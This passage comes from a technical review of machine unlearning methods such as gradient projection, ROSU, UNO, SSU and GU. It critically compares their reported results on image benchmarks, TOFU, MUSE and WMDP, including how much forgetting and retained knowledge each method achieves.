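|---|---|---|---|---|
| SalUn | 2.15 | 2.18 | 10.45 | 8.54 |
| Scissor Hands | 1.62 | 3.29 | 4.11 | 15.08 |
| Sum of the two losses | 3.15 | 3.51 | 4.28 | 15.64 |
| LUR | 0.89 | 2.62 | 3.96 | 8.07 |

LUR had the smallest gap in three of the four settings. Patel and Qiu write that it consistently had the smallest gap when forgetting 50%, but SalUn did better on CIFAR-10.

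LUR, Scissor Hands and the summed-loss baseline all prune the network once before unlearning, and this pruning accounts for much of the result. When Patel and Qiu removed the pruning step, LUR's gap when forgetting half of CIFAR-100 rose from 8.07 to 19.80, while the summed-loss baseline's gap was 23.60. When forgetting 10% of CIFAR-10 without pruning, LUR had a gap of 1.55 and the baseline 4.48. The look-ahead helped in every unpruned comparison, but on 10% of CIFAR-100 it reduced the gap by only 0.08.

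The evidence that gradient agreement caused the improvement is weaker. Patel and Qiu plotted the cosine between the two gradients in one layer near the end of the network. LUR's values were higher than the baseline's, but all were within about 0.1 of zero. Damping along stiff directions could explain the better scores equally well. Measuring uᵀH_r u with and without the look-ahead would help to separate the two explanations.

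LUR was also faster than explicit projection in most settings. LUR took 2.8 minutes to forget 10% of CIFAR-10, compared with 6.3 for Scissor Hands and 2.7 for SalUn. Its peak memory was 4.5 gigabytes, compared with 4.8 for Scissor Hands and 3.4 for SalUn.

### UNO: training the gradients to be orthogonal

Mandal and Gottwald (2025), in *UNO*, add orthogonality to the objective itself. Their method, unlearning via orthogonalization, minimises

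L_r + β cos²ϑ

where ϑ is the angle between the ordinary training gradients on the retain set and the forget set, g_r and h. The cosine is the coupling, so the penalty is lowest when the coupling is zero. Projection leaves these gradients as they are and changes the step, while UNO moves the model to weights where the gradients themselves are closer to orthogonal.

Changing a gradient requires second derivatives. The penalty adds a movement against

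[2β (g_r · h) / (‖g_r‖² ‖h‖²)] (H_r h⊥ + H_h g_r⊥)

where H_r and H_h are the Hessians of the training losses on the retain and forget sets, h⊥ is h without its part along g_r, and g_r⊥ is g_r without its part along h. The cost of these Hessian-vector products grows in proportion to that of running the model once.

UNO uses curvature in nearly the opposite way to natural continual learning. Multiplying h⊥ by H_r magnifies the high-curvature directions, because movement along them turns the retain gradient fastest. UNO therefore relies on ordinary retain training to repair any damage this causes. Its objective also doesn't directly reward a higher loss on the forget set, so forgetting has to come from the change in the gradients and from training on the retain data alone.

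Mandal and Gottwald tested whether UNO could make small image generators stop producing the digit 1 or male faces, and make a diffusion model with 675 million parameters draw labradors when asked for golden retrievers. A classifier measured the share of generated images that still showed the class to be forgotten, and a run succeeded when this share fell below 2%, or 18% for the dogs. The table also gives the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far the generated images differ statistically from real ones, so lower is better.

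| Task | Method | Time to succeed | Forgotten kind after five steps | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 1 | Gradient surgery | 1.02 s | 5% | 23.0 |
| Digit 1 | UNO | 0.055 s | 0% | 21.8 |
| Male faces | Gradient surgery | did not succeed | 11% | 176.0 |
| Male faces | UNO | 0.53 s | 0% | 174.3 |
| Golden retrievers | Gradient surgery | 7.6 s | 70% | 12.3 |
| Golden retrievers | UNO | 6.4 s | 0% | 11.8 |

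The original models had FIDs of 20.7, 166.3 and 12.7, so UNO did little visible harm to image quality. It needed far fewer steps than gradient surgery, although each step took between 2.6 and 9.6 times as long. A variant that alternates UNO with gradient surgery was even faster on the digits and faces.

The comparison provides little evidence about the projection methods in the earlier sections, because "gradient surgery" here refers to a different method. It takes only a retain-training step, with the component along h removed. To first order, that step leaves the training loss on the forget set unchanged, so any forgetting on the digits and faces must come from curvature and accumulated drift, which may be why it was slow. Mandal and Gottwald treat ordinary projected gradient ascent as a separate method and found that it needed a carefully tuned learning rate to avoid catastrophic forgetting,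 as expected from the curvature argument.

The dog experiment also trains the model to draw labradors in response to the old label, which gives both methods a direct forgetting signal. In this experiment, the difference in time between the two methods was small.

Mandal and Gottwald attribute UNO's speed to the curvature information in its steps. In the dog experiment, the coupling started at about 0.8 and fell as the model forgot. It also fell under gradient surgery, which has no orthogonality penalty, so lower coupling may be partly a result of forgetting. After three UNO steps, the penalty was about a hundredth of the retain loss, and the rest of the run was mostly retain training.

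A relearning test gave mixed results. Mandal and Gottwald trained each unlearned model for 50 steps on 20 forgotten images and compared its recovery with that of a model trained only on retain data. UNO recovered 27% as much as this control on the digits but 136% as much on the faces, which suggests that the knowledge of the faces was still in the weights. Each figure comes from a single run. Slow recovery can also mean that the model is broken. Gradient ascent recovered nothing on the digits, but it had already ruined the images (FID 612).

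### When the two sets share curvature

Chang and Khanna (2026), in *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning*, ask when combined forgetting and retain training moves a model away from its old minimum. They assume that the model fits every example perfectly and that each example's loss is quadratic near that minimum. If w is the displacement from the minimum, the gradient on example i is H_i w, where H_i is that example's Hessian. Each update lowers the loss on a retain batch with weight 1 − ω and raises the loss on a forget batch with weight ω.

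Without sampling noise, one direction at a time is easy to analyse. If both sets have curvature c along a direction, a step with learning rate η multiplies the displacement by

1 − η(1 − 2ω)c

With η = 0.1, ω = 0.3 and c = 1, this factor is 0.96, and less than 2% of the displacement is left after 100 steps. Retain training therefore cancels forgetting along directions where the two sets share curvature. If only the forget set has curvature along the direction, retain training doesn't resist forgetting. The factor is then 1 + ηωc = 1.03, and after 100 steps the displacement is 19 times its initial size.

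The main theorem adds the noise from random batches. It uses a *coherence* σ, which is high when pairs of examples from the two sets curve along the same directions, and a matrix M that averages weighted sums of retain and forget Hessians. The model moves away from the minimum without limit if the largest eigenvalue of M is at least

√2 σ / {η [(1 − ω) n_f √(n_r/B − 1) + ω n_r √(n_f/B − 1)]}

where n_r and n_f are the sizes of the two sets and B is the batch size. Higher coherence raises this threshold, so the model is harder to dislodge. A companion theorem shows that below a similar threshold there are some sets of Hessians for which the model returns to the minimum. In simulations with 50 examples in each set, the two thresholds closely followed the observed boundary, especially for batches of ten or more.

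The theorem concerns escape from the old minimum caused by sampling noise. If both batches include all the data, the square roots are zero and the condition can never hold. Part of the noise comes from retain batches, and noise can move the model in directions that destroy retained knowledge. The model must leave the old minimum to forget, but it may also lose everything else it learned.

Chang and Khanna also argue that models that memorize their data forget it more easily. When examples share little signal and the model fits the noise in each one, the examples' curvatures point in different directions, so coherence should be low. Chang and Khanna's theorem for a small network supports this only weakly, because it compares only upper bounds on coherence, and those bounds differ by at most a factor of two between pure noise and pure signal.

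In their test on CIFAR-10, they added random noise to the images to encourage memorization, then ran unlearning on 10% of the training set. After 450 steps, the forget-set loss was 2.5 with the least noise and 5.6 with the most, and the standard deviations were about 2. The results don't include accuracy on the retained images, so it's unclear whether the models trained on noisier images forgot more selectively or collapsed faster.

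Chang and Khanna's account suggests that projection has a benefit beyond avoiding damage to retained knowledge. They argue that methods that confine forgetting and retention to different subspaces lower the coherence, so that retain training no longer cancels forgetting, but they did not test this.

### Repeated deletion requests

A deployed model may receive one deletion request after another, which lengthens the total path of its updates. According to *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning*, successive requests often intensify the loss of useful knowledge. They also add a second kind of interference, because later updates can undo earlier forgetting. *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (2025) reports this in experiments and suggests that later requests may restore some of the parameters that earlier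 ones changed.

*Orthogonal Gradient Projection for Continual LLM Unlearning* applies projection to the second problem. Its method, ONPO (Orthogonal Negative Preference Optimization), stores gradients from previous unlearning requests and removes the part of each new update that lies in their span. To first order, the projected update leaves the earlier forgetting objectives unchanged. On a version of TOFU with successive requests, ONPO achieved a better trade-off between forget quality and model utility than gradient ascent or NPO.

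ONPO's constraint protects earlier forgetting but not the retain data. A step orthogonal to every stored forgetting gradient can still raise the retain loss, so protecting retained knowledge requires a retain term or a second set of protected directions.

The stored gradients become outdated, as a fixed retain subspace does, because they come from earlier versions of the model. They are also computed from the data that someone asked to delete, so a developer legally required to erase that data would need to check whether the gradients reveal any of it.

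*On Large Language Model Continual Unlearning* separates unlearning requests by training low-rank adapters that are orthogonal across requests. A separate detector measures how similar each input is to the unlearned data. The forgetting holds only if this detector recognises rephrased questions about the unlearned material. The method is meant for developers who no longer have access to earlier data.

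Full orthogonality can also remove useful forgetting. If a developer unlearns two similar authors in turn, the second forgetting update may point largely in the same direction as the first. At a cosine of 0.8, projection leaves only 36% of the second update's forget gain per step, even though the removed part would have further suppressed the first author's answers rather than restored them. Removing that part may be worthwhile if those answers are already at the level of a retrained model, so that further forgetting would overshoot. If the only concern is that old knowledge might return, a one-sided rule like GRU's, which projects only when the new update conflicts with the old forgetting objective, would keep more of the forget gain.

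## When forget and retain data overlap

Projection changes a forgetting update only to the extent that the update overlaps with the retain gradients, so how much it helps retention and how much it weakens forgetting both depend on that overlap.

### Measured coupling

*Retain-Neutral Surrogates for Min-Max Unlearning* measures the coupling on the full forget and retain sets. The coupling was low when an image classifier had to forget a whole class, but close to 1 when it had to forget a random 10% of its training images. It was also high when a language model had to forget the fictional authors in the TOFU benchmark.

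This order makes sense because randomly chosen images resemble the retained ones, while a whole class relies more on its own features and output weights.

The coupling of a trained model can be fragile, however. At an exact minimum of the total training loss, the gradients of the two sets cancel:

n_f h + n_r g_r = 0

where n_f and n_r are the sizes of the sets. Unless both gradients are zero, they point in opposite directions and the coupling is −1, whatever the forget set contains. A coupling near 1 therefore means that training stopped short of such a minimum, or that weight decay kept the model away from it, leaving a small gradient that all the data share. The coupling may change as soon as unlearning moves the model.

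Sampling noise also lowers the coupling between individual batches. Suppose the full forget and retain sets have the same average gradient, and each example's gradient differs from that average by an unrelated error ten times as long. Two batches of 128 examples then have a coupling of only 0.56. Projecting the forget batch's gradient against the retain batch's leaves 68% of the forget gain on the sampled forget examples, but only 44% of the forget gain and 44% of the damage on the full sets. What remains is mostly specific to the sampled images, which is useful for forgetting random images because a retrained model would still recognise their classes.

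An accurate estimate of the retain gradient should therefore matter more when the coupling is high, and the experimental results are consistent with this. With random forget sets, larger retain batches gave higher retain accuracy and smoother training. In class removal, forgetting succeeded at every batch size, although very small batches sometimes caused temporary drops in retain accuracy.

### ROSU: a neutral step inside a min-max procedure

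Min-max unlearning alternates between two opposed goals. It first looks for a small displacement δ of the weights that raises the training loss on the forget set as much as possible. It then updates the original weights θ to lower the retain loss at the displaced point, so the outer problem is to minimise

L_r(θ + δ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ

An earlier method, UAM (unlearning-aware minimization), moves the model's parameters a distance ρ along h, the training gradient on the forget set. When the coupling between h and the retain gradient g_r is positive, this step also raises the retain loss by about ρ‖g_r‖ times the coupling.

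ROSU (Retain-Orthogonal Surrogate Unlearning) allows only displacements that are orthogonal to the retain gradient. Each update has five steps:

1. Compute h and g_r on a forget batch and a retain batch.
2. Remove the part of h along g_r, which leaves h⊥, and scale it to length ρ: δ = ρ h⊥ / ‖h⊥‖.
3. Compute the retain gradient g̃ at the displaced point θ + δ.
4. Form the retain correction v = g̃ + (ρ / ‖h⊥‖) g̃′, where g̃′ is g̃ without its parts along g_r and δ.
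5. Change the weights by βδ − ηv, where β sets the amount of forgetting and η is the learning rate of the retain step.

If h⊥ is almost zero, ROSU takes an ordinary retain-training step instead.

In the running example, h = (3, 4) and g_r = (0, 2). With ρ = 0.1, UAM's displacement is (0.06, 0.08), which to first order raises the forget set's training loss by 0.5 and the retain loss by 0.16. ROSU's displacement is (0.1, 0), which to first order raises the forget set's training loss by 0.3 and leaves the retain loss unchanged.

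The forgetting part of the final update, βδ, is the ordinary projected ascent step scaled to a chosen length. ROSU adds this step directly to the weights and passes only v to the optimizer, so momentum doesn't disturb the neutrality of βδ. ROSU differs from simpler projection methods mainly in its retain step, which uses a gradient from the displaced point and amplifies part of it. The amplification is greatest when h⊥ is short, which tends to happen when the coupling is high.

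### The theorem on the two displacements

Let φ be the angle between h and g_r, so that cos φ is the coupling, and let Λ be an upper bound on the curvature of the retain loss along both displacements. The theorem in *Retain-Neutral Surrogates for Min-Max Unlearning* has two parts. First, ROSU's displacement changes the retain loss by at most ½Λρ². Second, the retain losses at the two displaced points satisfy

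L_r(θ + δ_UAM) − L_r(θ + δ_ROSU) ≥ ρ‖g_r‖ cos φ − Λρ²

The proof expands both losses to second order. UAM's displacement has a linear term and ROSU's has none, and each curvature term is at most ½Λρ² in size. ROSU's point is therefore guaranteed a lower retain loss if

cos φ > Λρ / ‖g_r‖

In the example, this holds when Λ is below 16. When the gradients are nearly orthogonal, the two displacements are nearly the same, differing by at most √2 ρ |cos φ|.

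A well-fitted model has a small retain gradient, so the condition holds only for very small ρ. The theorem also compares displacements of equal length, at which ROSU's forget gain is only sin φ times UAM's. To match UAM's gain, ROSU would need a displacement 1/sin φ times as long, which multiplies the bound on its curvature term by 1/sin² φ. The table compares the methods at equal length and at equal forget gain for Λρ/‖g_r‖ = 0.1, in multiples of ρ‖g_r‖.

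| Coupling | Guaranteed advantage, equal length | Guaranteed advantage, equal forget gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.39 |
| 0.99 | 0.89 | −1.57 |

A negative value means only that the bound gives no guarantee. When steps of equal length are compared, the guarantee improves as the coupling rises to 1, which supports the paper's claim that ROSU helps most when the gradients are strongly aligned. When steps that achieve equal forgetting are compared, the guarantee is best at an intermediate coupling. Close to 1, little of the forgetting update remains after the retain-aligned part is removed, so the neutral step has to be so long that curvature can cancel its advantage.

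### Gaps to retraining

The vision experiments used ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and a VGG network on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 classes. The table gives the distance from a retrained model, which is the sum of the differences in accuracy, in percentage points, on retained, forgotten and test images.

| Forget set | PCGrad | OrthoGrad | GU | UAM | ROSU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
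| CIFAR-10, one class | 3.70 | 4.70 | 18.70 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| CIFAR-10, random 10% | 4.08 | 2.05 | 6.47 | 2.43 | 0.26 |
| CIFAR-100, one class | 5.47 | 10.46 | 22.26 | 1.36 | 0.14 |
| CIFAR-100, random 10% | 11.80 | 8.93 | 25.86 | 2.54 | 0.67 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, one class | 2.52 | 3.37 | 3.74 | 1.27 | 0.01 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, random 10% | 26.57 | 14.67 | 40.73 | 16.35 | 3.74 |

ROSU had the smallest gap in every setting. It reduced UAM's gap by about one point when forgetting a class and by 1.9 to 12.6 points when forgetting random images. This matches the measured coupling, but UAM also had less room for improvement on the class tasks. The pattern disappears in relative terms. On CIFAR-100, ROSU cut UAM's gap by 90% when forgetting a class and by 74% when forgetting random images.

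Projection alone can't explain the ranking, because PCGrad, OrthoGrad and GU all project too. UAM, which does not project, beat all three in four of the six settings. OrthoGrad did better than UAM in the other two, both of which used random forget sets.

The baselines were also simplified. The GU version used ordinary geometry and a basis of per-example gradients instead of GU's running basis. Both GU and OrthoGrad ran without momentum or weight decay. On random Tiny-ImageNet images, most of GU's gap from retraining came from too little forgetting. Its accuracy on the forget set was 99.98%, compared with 60.25% after retraining.

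The summed gap leaves out privacy, on which ROSU matched the retrained model less closely than on accuracy. A separate test used a classifier trained to detect whether an image had been in the training data. For a model retrained on Tiny-ImageNet without the random forget set, the classifier labelled 64.5% of the forgotten images as unseen. It labelled 47.3% as unseen after ROSU and 54.5% after a simpler method that fine-tunes with a penalty favouring sparse weights. The simpler method was also closer than ROSU to retraining on this test when the forget set was random images from CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100.

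### Projection and the added retain step

The component ablations remove one part of ROSU's update at a time. The table gives the same summed gap to retraining.

| Forget set | Full ROSU | Without the amplified part of v | Projected forgetting step only | Retain step only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one class | 0.17 | 0.15 | 26.22 | 99.96 |
| CIFAR-10, random 10% | 0.26 | 1.03 | 285.64 | 4.93 |
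| CIFAR-100, one class | 0.14 | 1.03 | 16.46 | 99.96 |
| CIFAR-100, random 10% | 0.67 | 12.86 | 251.97 | 8.75 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, one class | 0.01 | 0.01 | 148.38 | 100.29 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, random 10% | 3.74 | 8.16 | 219.45 | 31.69 |

Used alone, the projected forgetting step reduced accuracy on retained images to between 0.5% and 1.4% in all three settings with a random forget set, even though each step left the loss on its retain batch unchanged to first order. There was no retain step to correct the damage from curvature and from errors in the estimated gradient. Projection protected retained knowledge better when the forget set was a whole class, with retain accuracy ending at 87% on CIFAR-10 and 93% on CIFAR-100.

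The retain step alone kept retain accuracy above 99% in all six settings but caused little forgetting. Accuracy on a class meant to be forgotten stayed at about 99.9%. This makes sense because the outer objective doesn't directly reward high loss on the forget set at the model's final weights.

Both parts are therefore necessary, but the ablation doesn't measure what projection adds. Measuring this would require a run with the same retain step and a forgetting step of the same length along the unprojected gradient. UAM is the closest substitute for that run, though its objective has no separate forgetting step.

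Removing the amplified part of v made the largest difference for random images from CIFAR-100, where forget accuracy rose from 78.0% to 90.0%, against a target of 77.7%. The amplification speeds up retain training in directions that neither lie along the retain gradient nor undo the current forgetting step. A higher learning rate for the retain step might have some of the same effect, so the comparison doesn't establish that the choice of directions matters.

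Two other results suggest that the theorem doesn't explain ROSU's low gaps. Its first-order advantage is proportional to ρ, but changing ρ tenfold on random CIFAR-100 images left the gap between 0.67 and 0.73. The forgetting step in those runs had a fixed length that didn't depend on ρ. ROSU approximates the gradient of its outer objective by replacing the forget loss's Hessian with the identity matrix, and runs that used the true Hessian collapsed in the two most strongly coupled random settings. ROSU's success in those settings seems to depend on how it combines forgetting with retain training, and not only on where it evaluates the retain loss.

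### Conflict in weak singular directions

A single coupling value can hide conflict in some directions and agreement in others. In *Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning*, Bai, Zheng and colleagues (2026) look for conflict inside each weight matrix. Their method, Spectral Saliency Unlearning (SSU), decomposes the combined gradient G = G_f + G_r into perpendicular directions, each with a singular value that measures its strength. By default, it drops the weakest 30% of these directions and updates the weights with the rest.

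For a singular direction v, let f and r be the lengths of G_f v and G_r v, and let a be the cosine between them. Here G_f is the gradient of the forget loss, which the method lowers, so a negative a means conflict. The singular value s is the length of the sum of the two vectors:

s² = f² + r² + 2fra

If s is small compared with f + r, the two vectors must largely cancel. Precisely, if s ≤ κ(f + r) for some κ below 1/√2, then

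a ≤ 2κ² − 1

which is negative. This follows from the formula for s² because f² + r² is at least 2fr.

Bai and colleagues also prove that a small enough step along a singular direction with conflict lowers one of the two losses and raises the other. They assume that both losses are smooth and that a is below some negative constant. In another proposition, they prove that a direction with enough agreement has a larger singular value than one with enough conflict, provided that the strengths of the forget and retain gradients do not vary too much between directions.

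That last assumption matters because SSU uses only the singular value to decide which directions to drop. If two gradients of length 0.1 agree perfectly, then s = 0.2, and SSU may drop that direction even though it helps both forgetting and retention. If the forget gradient has length 10 and the retain gradient has length 1 and points in exactly the opposite direction, then s = 9, and SSU probably keeps the direction despite the conflict.

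The directions SSU drops because of cancellation also do little damage. For an opposed pair with lengths 1.1 and 1, the singular value is 0.1, and a step of size η lowers the forget loss by 0.11η and raises the retain loss by 0.10η, almost as much. But the opposed pair with lengths 10 and 1, which SSU keeps, raises the retain loss by 9η, 90 times as much as the first pair. SSU therefore removes directions that forget inefficiently, but the remaining step can still raise the retain loss.

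In experiments on forgetting random images, Bai and colleagues added SSU to SalUn, which updates only the weights most relevant to the forget set. The gap is the average difference from a retrained model over four measures, including a test for membership in the training data.

| Forget set | SalUn | SalUn with SSU |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random 10% | 1.21 | 1.10 |
| CIFAR-10, random 50% | 3.91 | 3.21 |
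| Tiny-ImageNet, random 10% | 7.40 | 5.35 |

The two larger improvements came from stronger forgetting, not better retention. On half of CIFAR-10, SSU lowered accuracy on the retained images from 97.4% to 94.9% and test accuracy from 91.3% to 89.4%. On Tiny-ImageNet, SSU lowered forget accuracy from 74.1% to 56.5%, close to the retrained model's 59.4%. Test accuracy also fell, from 53.3% to 51.3%, further below the retrained model's 59.9%. These results don't fit the explanation that SSU works mainly by avoiding damage to retained knowledge.

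The benefit was clearer for an image generator trained to forget one CIFAR-10 class. Averaged over five classes, the Fréchet Inception Distance on the remaining classes fell from 20.6 to 15.7. On TOFU, SSU raised the average of utility and forgetting scores by 0.0125 over the best baselines and improved on them in five of six comparisons.

Bai and colleagues use the same argument to explain SalUn. If a weight's combined gradient is much smaller than its forget and retain gradients, those two gradients must have opposite signs. But SalUn selects weights only by the size of their forget gradient, computed on the original model, so the argument doesn't directly apply to it.

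### Models with less entangled knowledge

Comparing forgetting a class with forgetting random images changes the data, the amount to forget and the target accuracy as well as the coupling. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) kept the data and the unlearning methods fixed and varied the model. They trained six language models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia. Biology articles, 3.7% of the training text, formed the forget set. Articles on medicine, chemistry and the earth sciences formed an "adjacent" set, and everything else was the retain set.

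Wybitul and colleagues used Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM) to separate biology from the rest. They reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units in each layer for biology. During SGTM, training on biology articles updated only this subnetwork. For a random 10% of the other articles, the model predicted the text with the subnetwork switched off, and training on the remaining 90% updated all the weights as usual. The six models used SGTM for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of their training steps.

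Three measures of the distance between the models' internal representations confirmed that more SGTM separated biology further from the retained topics. The largest change came between 40% and 60%.

The experiment then applied three unlearning methods to every model:

- Weighted gradient ascent (WGA) raises the loss on biology text, with more weight on words the model predicts confidently, while training on retained text.
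- Weight divergence regularization (WDR) trains on retained text while moving the weights away from their original values.
- Representation misdirection (RMU) pushes the model's internal activations on biology text in random directions and holds them in place on retained text.

None of the three is a projection method, so the experiment bears on the problem that projection addresses and not directly on the remedy.

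For the same rise in biology loss, the retain loss rose about four times as much in the fully entangled model as in the most disentangled ones under WGA and RMU. Under WDR it rose 1.3 times as much, with overlapping error ranges. RMU raised the retain loss very little in any model. The model with 20% SGTM performed about as well as the most disentangled ones.

This is good evidence that shared structure in a model contributes to collateral damage, but only indirect evidence about coupling, because Wybitul and colleagues measured representations, not gradients. They acknowledge that SGTM may also have changed other properties of the models. If the disentangled models also have lower coupling, projection would have less damage to prevent in them, and training a model this way would partly replace projection.

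### Knowledge next to the forget set

Unlearning damaged knowledge of the adjacent topics more than knowledge of the retained ones. The unlearning methods never trained on adjacent articles, so nothing in their objectives protected knowledge of them. Under WGA, the most entangled model lost about four times as much on the adjacent topics as the disentangled models did. The models ranked similarly under WDR, again with overlapping error ranges, but their order was unclear under RMU.

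Some of this loss may be legitimate forgetting. Articles on medicine contain biology, so a model trained without biology articles would probably predict them worse too. To measure collateral damage alone, an experimenter would have to compare the adjacent loss with that model's.

Projection likewise cannot account for neighbouring topics that its retain sample omits. Suppose the retained text gives the gradient (1, 0), the forgetting direction is (1, 2), and medicine, which the sample omits, has the gradient (1, 1). The unprojected step, η(1, 2), raises the loss on medicine by 3η. The projected step, η(0, 2), leaves the sampled retain loss unchanged to first order but still raises the loss on medicine by 2η. If medicine's gradient were (−1, 1), its loss would rise by η without projection and by 2η with it, because projection would remove the part of the step that lowers the loss on medicine.

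Even when the retain set is complete, high accuracy on it can hide a loss of accuracy on new images from the same classes. When OrthoGrad was used to forget a random 10% of CIFAR-100 in the ROSU experiments, accuracy on the retained training images was 99.6%, almost the same as the retrained model's. Test accuracy was 69.1%, compared with 76.7% after retraining.

A stable loss on sampled retain data shows that the model still fits those samples, but the model may have lost other knowledge it was meant to keep. A stronger evaluation would test it on fresh examples of the retained topics and on a separate set of neighbouring topics, and would use neither set in the projection or the repair training.

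## Results on language models

Most of the results below are weak evidence about whether a model keeps its wider knowledge, because experiments on TOFU usually measure retention on the same fictitious authors that the method uses as its retain set.

### GU on TOFU

Zhou and colleagues tested GU on Llama 3 models with one, three and eight billion parameters. They used eight forgetting methods and made each model forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors, which gives 72 combinations. They ran each with and without GU and counted how often GU changed four scores.

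| Score | Improved | Unchanged | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength, retain set | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Extraction strength, forget set | 38 | 13 | 21 |
| Privacy | 49 | 0 | 23 |
| Model utility | 62 | 0 | 10 |

The privacy score is higher when membership tests give similar results on the unlearned model and on a model trained only on the retained authors. GU made no score worse in 29 combinations, and in the other 43 it improved some scores and worsened others.

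The size of the changes depended heavily on the forgetting method. SatImp and WGA give different weights to the tokens of a forget-set answer, while UNDIAL and CEU train the model towards altered output probabilities. Each cell in the table below gives extraction strength without GU, then with it.

| Method, model size, share forgotten | Retain set (higher is better) | Forget set (lower is better) |
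|---|---|---|
| SimNPO, 1B, 10% | 0.464 → 0.535 | 0.184 → 0.110 |
| SimNPO, 3B, 5% | 0.607 → 0.798 | 0.247 → 0.109 |
| SimNPO, 8B, 1% | 0.826 → 0.828 | 0.310 → 0.118 |
| SatImp, 3B, 5% | 0.615 → 0.653 | 0.621 → 0.474 |
| UNDIAL, 3B, 10% | 0.354 → 0.787 | 0.042 → 0.040 |
| CEU, 3B, 10% | 0.035 → 0.557 | 0.033 → 0.033 |
| Gradient difference, 8B, 5% | 0.290 → 0.464 | 0.033 → 0.033 |
| WGA, 1B, 1% | 0.546 → 0.618 | 0.052 → 0.088 |
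| NPO, 3B, 5% | 0.145 → 0.133 | 0.060 → 0.063 |

The SimNPO results are the most impressive because both scores improved, and forgetting improved a lot. The paper's abstract reports gains of up to 62% in forgetting and 31% in retention with SimNPO, but these come from different runs. The 62% comes from the 8B model at 1%, where retention hardly changed, and the 31% comes from the 3B model at 5%.

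GU made SimNPO forget more, which first-order neutrality cannot explain, since projection reduces the forgetting from each step. The retain loss may be the cause. GU takes its retain gradient from a divergence that starts at zero, so at first this gradient counteracts forgetting less than ordinary training on the retained answers would. Running GU with this retain loss but no projection would test this explanation, but the published ablations don't include such a run.

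CEU alone reduced utility to zero at 5% and 10% on all three model sizes. With GU added, the 3B model kept its pre-unlearning utility of 0.67 at 10%, and its forget score stayed at 0.033.

That forget score is too low if the goal is to match retraining, since Llama models that never trained on TOFU score between 0.06 and 0.07. Because the counts above class every decrease as an improvement, some moves towards the target count as failures. With NPO on the 3B model at 5%, for example, the forget score rose from 0.060 to 0.063, closer to the 0.066 of the model without TOFU training. But retention fell in that run from 0.145 to 0.133, and utility from 0.48 to 0.43.

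Some of the retention gains are too large for projection to explain. With UNDIAL and GU, the 1B model reached a retain score of 0.69 at 10%, up from 0.65 before unlearning. Projection alone would at best have kept the score at 0.65, so additional training on the retained answers probably contributed.

Zhou and colleagues report the spread across random seeds only for SimNPO with GU on the 3B model, where it was about 0.01. They don't state the number of seeds or give a spread for SimNPO alone. The drop of 0.012 in the NPO example could therefore be due to chance, but the SimNPO and UNDIAL gains are almost certainly too large for that.

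They also compare answers to individual questions. In one example, the model was supposed to forget that the first book by the invented author Hina Ameen was *Manual of Mineralogy*. The GU model gave a different title, which they present as successful forgetting. But the model had already given a wrong title before unlearning, so this example can't show that GU removed anything. Another example is more persuasive. When asked why an author wrote a book on gut health, the SimNPO model nearly repeated the original answer, while the GU model gave a vague one about personal and professional interests.

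### GU on MUSE and WMDP

On the books task of MUSE, models unlearned with gradient difference or CEU could not answer questions about retained knowledge, scoring 0.0 ROUGE with and without GU. But adding GU to SimNPO raised ROUGE on retained knowledge from 0.51 to 0.60 and lowered extraction strength on the forget set from 0.141 to 0.081.

The results on the news task were also uneven. GU raised CEU's retained ROUGE from 0.0 to 0.43, while extraction strength on the forget set rose only from 0.008 to 0.018. But with NPO, all three reported scores got slightly worse. Extraction strength on the forget set rose from 0.102 to 0.118, retained ROUGE fell from 0.505 to 0.504, and the privacy score moved further from zero. The changes in ROUGE and privacy are tiny, but they contradict the paper's claim that retention gains on the news task are uniform.

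On WMDP, the experiment tried to remove knowledge of cybersecurity from Zephyr-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model. The table gives accuracy without and then with GU.

| Method | Cybersecurity (lower is better) | MMLU (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 44.5% | 58.5% |
| Gradient difference | 24.2% → 23.8% | 47.7% → 49.4% |
| CEU | 24.6% → 24.6% | 26.9% → 26.9% |
| NPO | 34.6% → 36.7% | 54.2% → 55.2% |
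| SatImp | 41.8% → 41.6% | 56.5% → 56.7% |
| SimNPO | 41.9% → 41.8% | 56.6% → 56.6% |
| UNDIAL | 38.3% → 37.9% | 56.0% → 56.1% |
| WGA | 24.6% → 38.2% | 25.5% → 55.0% |

GU changed the results most for WGA. It restored most of the model's general ability, but also much of its hazardous knowledge. After subtracting the 25% expected from guessing, the model with GU kept 90% of its original MMLU score and 68% of its original cybersecurity score.

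SimNPO barely removed any hazardous knowledge, and adding GU lowered accuracy only from 0.4192 to 0.4177. The paper's introduction reports this as a 0.36% reduction, a relative figure. Even if the test had used all 3,668 WMDP questions, the difference would be at most six questions.

GU gave its best result on this benchmark with gradient difference. Cybersecurity accuracy was already at the guessing level without GU, and adding GU raised MMLU accuracy by 1.7 points. With CEU, MMLU accuracy was close to guessing in both runs, although Zhou and colleagues write that no method's MMLU score collapses under GU.

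### Why equal forgetting is the fair test

Every unlearning method has settings that trade forgetting against retention, such as the learning rate and the number of steps. Lowering the learning rate usually reduces both forgetting and damage to retained knowledge, even without projection. If a projected model retains more but forgets less than an unprojected one, an unprojected run with a lower learning rate or fewer steps might have done just as well.

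In the running example, projection reduces the estimated rise in retain loss from 0.8 to zero, but it also reduces the fall in forget loss from 2.5 to 0.9. Without projection, cutting the step size from 0.1 to 0.036 gives the same 0.9 fall in forget loss and raises retain loss by 0.29. So for the same amount of forgetting, projection prevents a retain-loss rise of 0.29. The other 0.51 of its apparent benefit comes from forgetting less.

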